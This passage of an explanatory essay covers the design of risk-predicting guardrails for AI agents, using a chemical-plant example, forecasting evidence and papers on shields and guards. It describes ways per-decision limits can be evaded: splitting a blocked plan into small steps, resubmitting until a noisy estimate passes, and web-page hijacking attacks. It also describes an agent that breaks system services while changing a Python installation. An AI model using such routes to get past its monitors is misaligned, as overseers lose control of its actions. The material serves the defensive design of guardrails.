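| 1 year | 0.3% | 2% |
| 10 years | 2.8% | 18% |
| 50 years | 12% | 64% |
| 100 years | 22% | 87% |

With a 5% threshold, a guardrail that uses the average allows the stationery order at horizons of up to 18 years, while one that uses the cautious rule blocks it from three years on. The 64% is still a valid upper bound if either theory is true, but it helps little in choosing between actions. Bengio and colleagues note that tighter bounds of this kind generally hold less reliably.

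With more evidence, the rule would eventually drop the more dangerous theory, but with α = 0.01 this would take 91 years of running the plant without a fatal release. Records from other plants could shorten the wait if those plants have the same hazard.

Subtracting a baseline within each theory solves the problem for the stationery, which adds no risk under either theory, but not for actions that are slowly harmful under some plausible theory. Suppose that under one theory, with a probability of 2%, a new cleaning fluid weakens the pipes and adds 0.05 points to the hazard every year, while under all the others it is harmless. Over fifty years, the average excess risk is 0.04 points, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the fluid. With α = 0.01, the cautious rule gives 2.2 points and blocks it.

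At a one-year horizon, only theories that predict a quick accident can lead the cautious rule to block an action, but at fifty years, theories about corrosion, staff turnover and forgotten procedures can too. Such theories exist for almost any change to a plant, so a rule that is mildly strict at short horizons can block nearly everything at long ones.

### When every action gets the same estimate

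A predictor can also fail in the opposite way. If it has little evidence about the distant future, it may fall back on the *base rate*, the frequency of fatal releases at plants of this kind, and return 10% for every fifty-year question. The excess risk is then zero for every action, so the guardrail allows both the corroding liner (Action B) and the stationery. With a threshold on the total risk, it would either block both or allow both.

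Checking the predictor's calibration does not reveal this. If 10% of such plants do have a fatal release within fifty years, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The *Brier score*, the usual measure of accuracy, is not much better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a constant forecast equal to the base rate can score well when one outcome is much more common than the other.

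Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.0475 for events with a 5% base rate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test in which half the questions are about such events and half are like coin flips. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but can't predict the coin flips scores about 0.125, while always giving the base rate scores 0.149. For the plant's yearly hazard of 0.2%, always giving the base rate scores 0.002, so even a perfect predictor could improve on that by only 0.002.

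It also recommends reporting a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster much more than the Brier score does for giving a low probability to something that then happens. If a release occurs, forecasts of 5% and 0.1% have similar Brier scores, 0.90 and 1.00, but logarithmic scores of 3.0 and 6.9. Guardrail designers should also check whether the predictor gives higher probabilities to the actions that lead to harm.

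### How well people forecast 25 years ahead

There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed past long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to judge. Even precise ones can be hard to check, because the agency that measured the relevant quantity may have stopped measuring it.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores some forecasts made 25 years ahead. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a constant forecast that uses the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known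 in advance.

| Horizon | Nuclear status: forecasters | Nuclear status: base rate | Borders: forecasters | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' error scores more than doubled between the five-year and 25-year horizons. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because more of the events occur over a longer period and the base-rate forecast also scores worse. On nuclear status, the forecasters did slightly worse than the base rate at five years but beat it at ten and 25. On borders, they beat it at all three horizons, by the smallest margin at 25 years.

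Over 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country declared itself a nuclear power and 9% to the others, so their forecasts did not all converge. On border changes, specialists did no better than non-specialists. The non-specialists gave 46% to changes that happened within ten years and 7% to those that did not. Over 25 years the figures were 41% and 14%, so the gap narrowed from 39 points to 27.

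The forecasts of nuclear war converged much more as the horizon lengthened. Proliferation specialists put the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within ten years, and non-specialists put it at 13%. Within a hundred years, the figures were 40% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the specialists' better record at shorter horizons cannot reduce the uncertainty about later dates, since both groups give nearly the same forecasts for them.

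The two groups reached about 40% differently, however. At a constant hazard, the specialists' 5% per decade compounds to 40% over a century, exactly their answer, but the other group's 13% per decade compounds to 75%. Part of the shortfall may come from averaging people who disagree about the hazard, which lowers the long-run probability just as uncertainty about the hazard does. But Tetlock and colleagues found that in the nuclear-status and border forecasts too, people tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew. A predictor that learns from human writing may make the same error. Designers could ask it for yearly hazards under each theory and compound them with ordinary software.

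These results are encouraging for long-range forecasting, but they provide little evidence about whether forecasts can be as accurate as a guardrail needs. The samples were small, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance of doing well. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. That scale is too coarse to express the plant's 0.2% yearly hazard, let alone an excess risk of 0.1 percentage points.

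### AI forecasters at different lead times

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested language models on 1,367 real events from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices imply probabilities. The models forecast each event at several times before it was decided, using the same news reports and market prices. Many models were well calibrated, but as an event's outcome drew near, the models' forecasts adjusted to new information more slowly than the markets did.

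A short lead time therefore helps only if the predictor uses the evidence that arrives. Yang and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which models became less accurate about later events, even when they could retrieve relevant articles. None of this shows how well models forecast decades ahead. The test adds 20 events a day and included only those decided by October 11, 2025.

### Guardrails that look ahead

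Two guardrails from 2026 try to predict delayed harm instead of judging only what an agent has done so far. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate a computer. In its motivating example, an agent changes a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The project works, but system services that depended on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the whole system.

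For each proposed action, SafePred uses a language model to predict the next state of the screen and to describe the action's long-term effect in words. The description covers whether the action advances the task, creates irreversible obstacles, or departs from the user's goal. The model then lists the safety policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and must propose another action.

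SafePred's long-term prediction does not simulate one screen after another, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable when the environment may change or an attacker may interfere. This keeps errors from accumulating from step to step, but it also leaves the horizon without a stated number of steps.

On OS-Harm, a set of 100 computer tasks, the agent complied with the safety policies in 99% of tasks with SafePred, 93% with a rival guardrail that does not look ahead, and 87% with no guardrail. On WASP, which tests whether attackers can hijack an agent through text on web pages, the corresponding figures were 97.6%, 92.9% and 54.8%.

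The evidence about delayed harm is weaker. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term, and the agent complied in 93% of these without a guardrail. SafePred raised this to 100%, a difference of three tasks. Compliance fell back to 93% when they removed the long-term prediction and to 95.5% when they removed the short-term prediction instead, so the two versions differ by one task. The 35% task completion rate reported for the full system on long-term tasks is not useful here, because it repeats the system's rate for all 100 tasks. The other reported figures imply a rate of 25%, compared with 22.7% without long-term prediction, which is also a difference of one task.

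The tasks also do not show whether predicted harm later occurs. Chen and colleagues selected them by asking, for example, whether an action makes future problems harder to detect or reduces people's ability to review it. A language model then judged whether the agent complied with the policies. Storing a password in plain text can count as a violation even if nobody steals it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks mostly test immediate violations and do not represent delayed or cumulative harm.

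In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to write a forecast before giving a verdict. It reads the agent's work so far, summarises in three to six sentences what the agent will probably do next, and then labels the run safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. In training, half the reward for a summary depended on how well it matched what came next in a simulated run, and half on whether it led to the right label. Like SafePred, the guard has no fixed number of steps to look ahead.

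Averaged over four benchmarks, unsafe or attacker-directed behaviour succeeded in 7.1% of cases with this guard, 23.0% with six other defences and 39.7% with no defence. The largest improvement was on LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents notice dangers in long plans, where the rate fell from 84.2% without a guard to 7.5% with this one.

Xiong and colleagues also measured how much the forecasts contributed on three of the benchmarks. The guard let through 12.3% of cases without summaries, 7.2% with its own summaries, and 5.2% with summaries of what actually happened next. Perfect forecasts would therefore have removed only about two of the 7.2 percentage points. The remaining errors came from the guard misjudging outcomes it had been given.

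They then limited how much of each run the guard could see:

| Part of the run visible | Average over three benchmarks | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28.0% | 49.8% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 27.9% |
| 75% | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| 100% | 7.2% | 7.5% |

This is the closest either project comes to varying the lead time. The guard missed about four times as many cases when it was given only the first quarter. Some of the improvement when it was given more may come from having more opportunities to intervene, not from better forecasts. The figures also come from only one training run and one evaluation of each setting.

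The guard blocks an action only if it is labeled "unsafe". It lets "potentially unsafe" runs continue, and that label covers cases where harm is possible but not certain. A 5% chance that a liner will fail in year 20 would probably get that label. For delayed harm, the guard would need a probability and a threshold.

### Does ignorance justify a cutoff?

Some philosophers argue that the distant effects of our actions are too unpredictable to guide us. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Even trivial acts can affect who meets whom and who is later born, so their unforeseeable consequences may far outweigh the foreseeable ones. Lenman presents this as an objection to judging acts by their overall consequences.

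Hilary Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these effects give us no reason to favour one act over another. Sparing a stranger could lead to a tyrant's birth, but so could killing her, and without further evidence neither is more likely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The stationery order is an example, since the delivery van could delay a driver and so either cause an accident or prevent one. A sound predictor assigns the two outcomes equal probability, so no cutoff is necessary.

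Greaves takes *complex cluelessness* more seriously, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Suppose stricter safety measures would make the plant so expensive that its owner might move production abroad. The new site could have weaker rules and more accidents, or newer equipment and fewer accidents. An average over theories still gives a single figure, but whether it is positive or negative may depend on weights nobody can defend. The cautious rule blocks the measures if any plausible theory predicts enough additional deaths. Here designers could reasonably exclude the effect from the harm event or have the guardrail refer the decision to a person.

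This does not justify ignoring everything after a certain date. The liner may fail in year 20 through a known chemical process, and engineers can test how fast the material corrodes. The effect of moving production abroad may be impossible to predict even two years ahead. A cutoff between those dates would exclude the liner failure even though it is easier to predict. Discounting by date to account for uncertainty is the same mistake.

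Cluelessness also does not make blocking the safer choice. If the guardrail refuses the new valve (Action E), that too affects who works at the plant and where the company invests, and these effects are no easier to foresee than those of replacing the valve. The engineers do know that the old valve has twice the yearly hazard of the new one.

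## Setting thresholds that match the horizon

The guardrail at the chemical plant has so far used the same limit, 0.1 percentage points of excess risk, at every horizon. The yearly hazard that a fixed limit allows falls as the horizon gets longer, so designers who change the horizon have to change the limit too. It is easier to choose the two together.

### One tolerated rate, many limits

A convenient starting point is a yearly rate. Suppose the designers will accept an action that adds at most c = 0.01% a year to the plant's hazard, or one more fatal release in 10,000 years. By the formula for cumulative harm, the matching limit over T years is

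C(T) = 1 − (1 − c)^T.

Solving for c gives the yearly rate that any existing limit implies:

c = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/T).

| Horizon | Limit that matches 0.01% a year | Yearly rate that a fixed 0.1-point limit accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 points | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 0.10 points | 0.01% |
| 50 years | 0.50 points | 0.002% |

The 0.1-point limit matches what the designers intended only at ten years. If they lengthen the horizon to fifty years and keep the limit, the guardrail blocks an action that adds 0.005% a year, half the rate they meant to accept. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If they start with a limit of 0.50 points over fifty years, find that the predictor is unreliable beyond the first year, and shorten the horizon to one year without lowering the limit, the guardrail allows an action that adds 0.4 points every year. Over fifty years, that action adds about 16 points.

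A discounted limit needs a similar conversion. A limit of 0.01% a year becomes 0.05 points at γ = 0.8 and 0.50 points at γ = 0.98.

The log-odds rule needs almost no conversion between horizons for a lasting danger. Raising the plant's hazard from 0.2% to 0.21% a year raises the log-odds by 0.049 over one year and 0.051 over fifty. The right α still depends on the plant's background risk.

Even a threshold that matches its horizon can let through a risk that comes all at once. Restarting the line with the worn seal (Action A) adds 0.45 points over fifty years, which is below the 0.50-point limit. But all of that risk falls in the first year, and it is 45 times the 0.01 points the designers meant to accept for that year.

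The plant's background risk also helps the restart slightly by reducing excess risk at long horizons. Designers can correct for this by multiplying C(T) by the baseline survival probability. The seal then narrowly fails at 50 years but still passes from 51 years on.

### A limit for each date

The designers can instead set limits at several dates and require an action to meet all of them. Milosevic and colleagues describe such a constraint, which requires the probability of surviving through step t to be at least 1 − δ_t, with a separate tolerance δ_t for each step. Their own method replaces these constraints with the single discounted one.

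They prove that meeting every dated limit guarantees the discounted limit, provided that the discounted limit is no stricter than the weighted average of the dated ones. Meeting the discounted limit does not guarantee the dated ones. In their counterexample, a run is certain to fail at a particular step and not before. If that step is late enough, the discounted survival probability is arbitrarily close to one. The worn seal also meets the discounted limit while breaking a dated one, but its harm comes early. At γ = 0.98 it adds 0.45 points of discounted harm, below the matching limit of 0.50, but its first-year harm is fifty times the dated limit.

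The same idea works for excess risk. With the three limits that match 0.01% a year, the five actions do as follows:

| Action | 1 year, limit 0.01 | 10 years, limit 0.10 | 50 years, limit 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, restart with a worn seal | +0.50, fails | +0.49, fails | +0.45, passes |
| B, waste behind a corroding liner | 0, passes | 0, passes | +4.5, fails |
| C, fewer inspections | +0.05, fails | +0.49, fails | +2.2, fails |
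| D, stationery | 0, passes | 0, passes | 0, passes |
| E, new valve | +0.20, fails | −0.69, passes | −4.4, passes |

The schedule catches the seal early and the liner late, which none of these limits does alone. But it also blocks the valve, and adding more dates can only make a schedule stricter.

The limits do not have to follow a constant rate, however. If the designers raise the first-year limit to 0.25 points and keep the other two, the valve passes and the other four verdicts stay the same. The higher limit allows more risk early on, but later benefits must offset it. A one-off risk of 0.2 points with no later benefit passes in the first year but fails at ten years. This works only for excess risk, which can fall over time. The total probability of harm never falls, so setting its first-year limit above its ten-year limit would have no effect.

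A limit of 0.25 points happens to suit this valve, but a more dangerous repair would still fail it. Designers who do not know which repairs the plant will need must decide in advance how large a temporary risk they would accept for a later gain.

A schedule with only three dates also leaves gaps. A liner with a 0.4% chance of failing in year 11 meets all three limits, because the next check after year 10 is at year 50, when the limit is much higher. A limit for every year closes these gaps up to the last date. This adds little work if the predictor estimates yearly hazards and software compounds them. If the predictor answers a separate question for each date, the software should check that the answers are consistent, because a release within ten years is at least as likely as a release within one.

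### Many decisions that each pass

All these limits apply to one action at a time, so an agent can double the plant's hazard by making twenty lasting changes that each add the tolerated 0.01% a year.

One-off risks add up in the same way. If the guardrail approves a thousand actions and each independently adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal release, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The total depends on how the risks are related. It could be as low as 0.1% if all the actions are dangerous only because of the same hidden fault and would all cause harm together, and it would be 100% if harm from any one action ruled out harm from the others.

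The simulated gambling game in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues shows how this can make a guardrail fail even when its predictions are perfect. An agent plays a slot machine with ten arms for up to 25 turns and learns from the payouts which arms pay best. A payout above a certain level makes the machine explode and kills the agent. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Before each turn, a guardrail rules out every arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion on that turn exceeds a threshold C. If it rules out all ten, the game ends.

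Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each guardrail at several values of the threshold, C. One guardrail was given the true probability of an explosion for each arm. With this guardrail, almost no agents died when the threshold was low enough, but many died at C = 0.1, even though every estimate was exact. In a footnote, they calculate that if each of the 25 turns carried a risk of 0.1, the chance of dying during the game would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%.

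To keep the whole-game risk below 5%, the per-turn threshold would have to be about 0.002, a fiftieth of C = 0.1. At C = 0.1, the most permissive settings of the cautious rule also began to earn less, because agents died before they could collect more payouts. The strictest settings kept deaths low even at the higher thresholds, but only because they overestimated the risk of each turn, and they rejected almost every arm.

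### Smaller steps and more frequent questions

A fixed limit per question also makes the verdict depend on how the agent divides up its work. Suppose the cut in inspections covers ten production lines and adds 0.49 points over ten years. With a 0.1-point limit, the guardrail blocks it. If the agent asks about one line at a time, each cut adds about 0.05 points and passes. After ten requests, the plant is as dangerous as it would have been under the blocked proposal.

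The log-odds rule has the same weakness. If the guardrail compares each of the agent's steps with the situation just before it, the rises in log-odds add up across the sequence. With α = 0.1, ten steps just under the limit can multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7, and fifty can multiply them by almost 150.

An agent may split its work for innocent reasons. Software agents usually work in small steps, and a designer who makes the steps smaller to improve performance also loosens the guardrail without changing its threshold.

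The limit should also depend on how often the guardrail checks the risk. Suppose a guardrail decides whether a leaking pump can stay in use. With one check a year, covering the year ahead, a limit of 0.1 percentage points allows at most that much risk a year. With a check every morning, covering the day ahead, the same limit allows 0.1 points a day, which compounds to 31% over the year. To keep the yearly risk to 0.1 points, the daily limit should be about 0.0003 points.

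Asking repeatedly about the same action causes a different problem if the predictor's answers vary. If a dangerous restart has a 5% chance of receiving an estimate below the limit, an agent that can resubmit it twenty times has a 64% chance of getting it through. The guardrail can prevent this by storing its first estimate, or by averaging several estimates before it gives a verdict.

The most direct remedy for splitting is to ask about the whole plan. The guardrail would estimate the risk of cutting inspections on all ten lines before it allowed the first cut. But the agent may not have a complete plan, or may not report it, and somebody has to decide which actions belong together. A limit on the total risk of many decisions avoids the need to group them.

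### Dividing a budget equally

A *risk budget* is a total allowance of risk that many decisions share. The simplest way to divide a budget δ among N decisions is to let each add at most δ/N. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so the total risk is at most N × δ/N = δ, whether or not the risks are independent.

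If the plant's budget is one percentage point a year and the agent makes a thousand decisions in that time, each may add 0.001 points. Assuming independence would raise this share only slightly, to 0.001005 points.

The main problem is that such small shares rule out nearly all physical work at the plant and require very precise estimates. A risk of 0.001 points means one release in 100,000 attempts on average, so a predictor that simulated the plant 10,000 times would probably produce none. Equal division also wastes most of the budget. If 990 of the decisions are stationery orders that add no risk, the other ten could safely add 0.1 points each, but the rule still limits each to 0.001.

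The designers also need to know N in advance. For an agent that runs indefinitely, they can use shares that shrink fast enough to have a finite total. For example, if the kth decision may add δ / (k(k + 1)), the shares add up to exactly δ. With a budget of one percentage point, the first decision may add half a point, the tenth about 0.009 points, and the thousandth about 0.000001 points, or one in 100 million. The guarantee then lasts forever, but after a few weeks the agent can take almost no action that carries risk.

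Each source of risk can also have its own budget. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that attributes the risk from an AI system in use to its data, its hardware, and its models or algorithms. Risk here means the expected amount of harm over a specified period. If the estimated risk from one source rises, the monitor can restrict the system's use of that source. The aim is a probability of at least 1 − δ that all three risks stay within their budgets at each of the next T steps.

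Dividing δ equally would give each source a δ/(3T) chance of exceeding its budget at each step, or about 0.017% when δ = 5% and T = 100 steps. Separate budgets add further waste, because a system can't apply any unused hardware budget to its models.

Banerjee and Raju call their constraint an objective that monitors do not automatically achieve. Meeting it requires well-calibrated estimates of risks that nobody can observe directly, and interventions that can reduce those risks. The T steps start from the present, so the period they cover moves forward as the system runs. If ten successive periods each have an independent 5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 40%.

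### Keeping a running account

Keeping a running account wastes less of the risk budget. The guardrail starts with the whole budget and subtracts the estimated added risk of each action it approves. Stationery orders add no risk, so they leave the budget available for work that needs it. If the estimates are accurate and the balance never goes below zero, the total added risk stays within the budget.

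The guardrail then has to keep track of what it has approved. Milosevic and colleagues prove this with a small example in which two routes lead to the same state, one using none of the budget and the other using all of it. A risky action available in that state fits the budget only after the first route, so a rule based on the current state alone must be wrong in one of the two cases.

The order of decisions also matters. By March, a guardrail with a budget of one point a year might have approved convenient but unimportant work that uses 0.9 points. If the valve then needs replacing, which adds 0.2 points in the first year, the total would exceed the budget. The designers could reserve part of the budget for repairs, but they would have to guess how much.

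They also have to decide whether to credit improvements to the account. The new valve lowers the fifty-year risk by 4.4 points. If they credit all of that, the agent can cut inspections, which adds about 2.2 points, and still have more in the account than before. The plant would be safer than it was at the start, but less safe than with both the valve and the inspections.

An account has two time limits. The budget period is the time over which decisions share an allowance, and the horizon is the time after each action within which harm counts. If both are one year, the risk from the corroding liner uses none of the allowance, because the harm would come after both have ended. The guardrail should therefore count the full fifty-year risk of an action against the allowance on the day it approves the action. Even then, risk accumulates if the allowance renews every year. An agent that uses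 0.5 percentage points of fifty-year risk each year for fifty years can create a total risk of about 22% if the risks are independent.

### Why a guardrail cannot be both safe and fully permissive

An ideal guardrail would keep the total probability of harm within a limit and never interfere with an agent that would stay within it anyway. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that this is not always possible. For any limit strictly between zero and one, there is a situation with five states in which no guardrail can do both.

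In the paper's example, the limit is 50%. A coin toss could send the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door that leads to certain harm. An agent that would choose the dangerous door in only one room, whichever room it is, has a total risk of 50%, which is acceptable, but an agent that would choose it in both has a risk of 100%.

Suppose the agent is in the first room and tries to open the dangerous door. The shield can observe this, but not what the agent would have done in the second room. If the shield blocks the door, it interferes with an agent that would have been careful in the second room and was therefore within the limit. If it allows the agent through, it has to block the dangerous door in the second room, which interferes with an agent that would have been careful in the first.

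The difficulty disappears if the limit is zero. Any chance of harm is then too much, so the shield can check each door without information about what the agent would do elsewhere. The difficulty also disappears if the shield has the agent's complete policy in advance, but nobody can write out such a policy for an agent built on a large language model.

The paper offers two simple compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken compared with the safest available choices, weighting each addition by how likely the situation was. It never blocks an agent whose total risk is within the limit, but it can allow agents that exceed it. In the example, each room had a 50% chance of occurring, so the shield adds 50% for the dangerous door in either room. Either amount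 is within the limit, so the shield allows an agent that would choose the dangerous door in both rooms, even though its total risk is 100%.

Deducting the full risk would take 100% from the account in either room and block both doors. This would keep the total within the limit, but it would also block the two agents whose behaviour was acceptable. Designers who keep a running account therefore have to decide whether to scale the deductions, and only unscaled deductions guarantee that the total stays within the limit.

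A *pessimistic* shield instead assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the paper's experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield, which permits only the safest actions.

*Saturated* shields fall between these two. They guarantee the limit, and allowing any further policy would break it. In the example, one such shield allows the dangerous door in the first room but never in the second. Somebody has to choose which room gets the allowance, and neither choice is neutral.

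The paper describes a way to build shields of this kind gradually from records of what agents have tried to do. The method adds one recorded choice at a time and keeps it only if the total risk would stay within the limit under the worst policy the shield allows. The result depends on the order of the records, because an unimportant choice that comes early can use up the risk allowance needed for a useful one. A version that learns during use blocks each new risky choice the first time and can allow it only from the next episode on, because updating the shield mid-episode can break the guarantee. The method may also need a very large set of records, since it treats the same choice after two different histories as two cases.

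### Separate thresholds for one answer and a whole deployment

*Safety from Honesty* (Bengio et al.) combines the log-odds limit α on each answer with a system-level threshold, A_safe, on the rise in log-odds from the whole deployment.

The two thresholds also apply to different probabilities. The guardrail compares α with the predictor's own estimate for each question. A_safe applies to the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give with the same data and unlimited computing power. Nobody can calculate that probability for a real deployment, so the guardrail does not check it. A_safe is used in the safety theorem, which bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose guarded deployment would exceed A_safe.

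The argument for that bound is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. But an accurate predictor could also exceed A_safe if enough answers each raised the log-odds by slightly less than α. A small α helps, but the more answers the system will give, the smaller α must be.

Neither threshold can be derived from the other without an assumption about how the effects of single answers combine over the whole deployment. The simplest assumption is that the rises add up, so that N answers raise the log-odds by at most N × α. This holds if the guardrail measures each rise given all earlier answers and no later ones. The actual rule instead holds the procedure for all other questions fixed, so its rises need not add up exactly. Its context may include past questions but does not have to. Without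 them, the guardrail could release two halves of a dangerous set of instructions to the same person because each half looked harmless alone.

If designers can establish such a relation, they can divide the total among the answers in a bounded deployment. Suppose they want the whole deployment to at most double the odds of harm, so that A_safe is 0.69, and they shut the system down after 1,000 answers. Dividing A_safe equally gives α = 0.0007, so no answer may raise the odds by more than about 0.07%. If the number of answers is unlimited, no fixed α above zero is small enough to keep the total within A_safe.

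Keeping a running total in log-odds would let the system give a few riskier answers and many harmless ones. But once it had used up A_safe, it would have to withhold every answer that added any risk, possibly long before the deployment was due to end.
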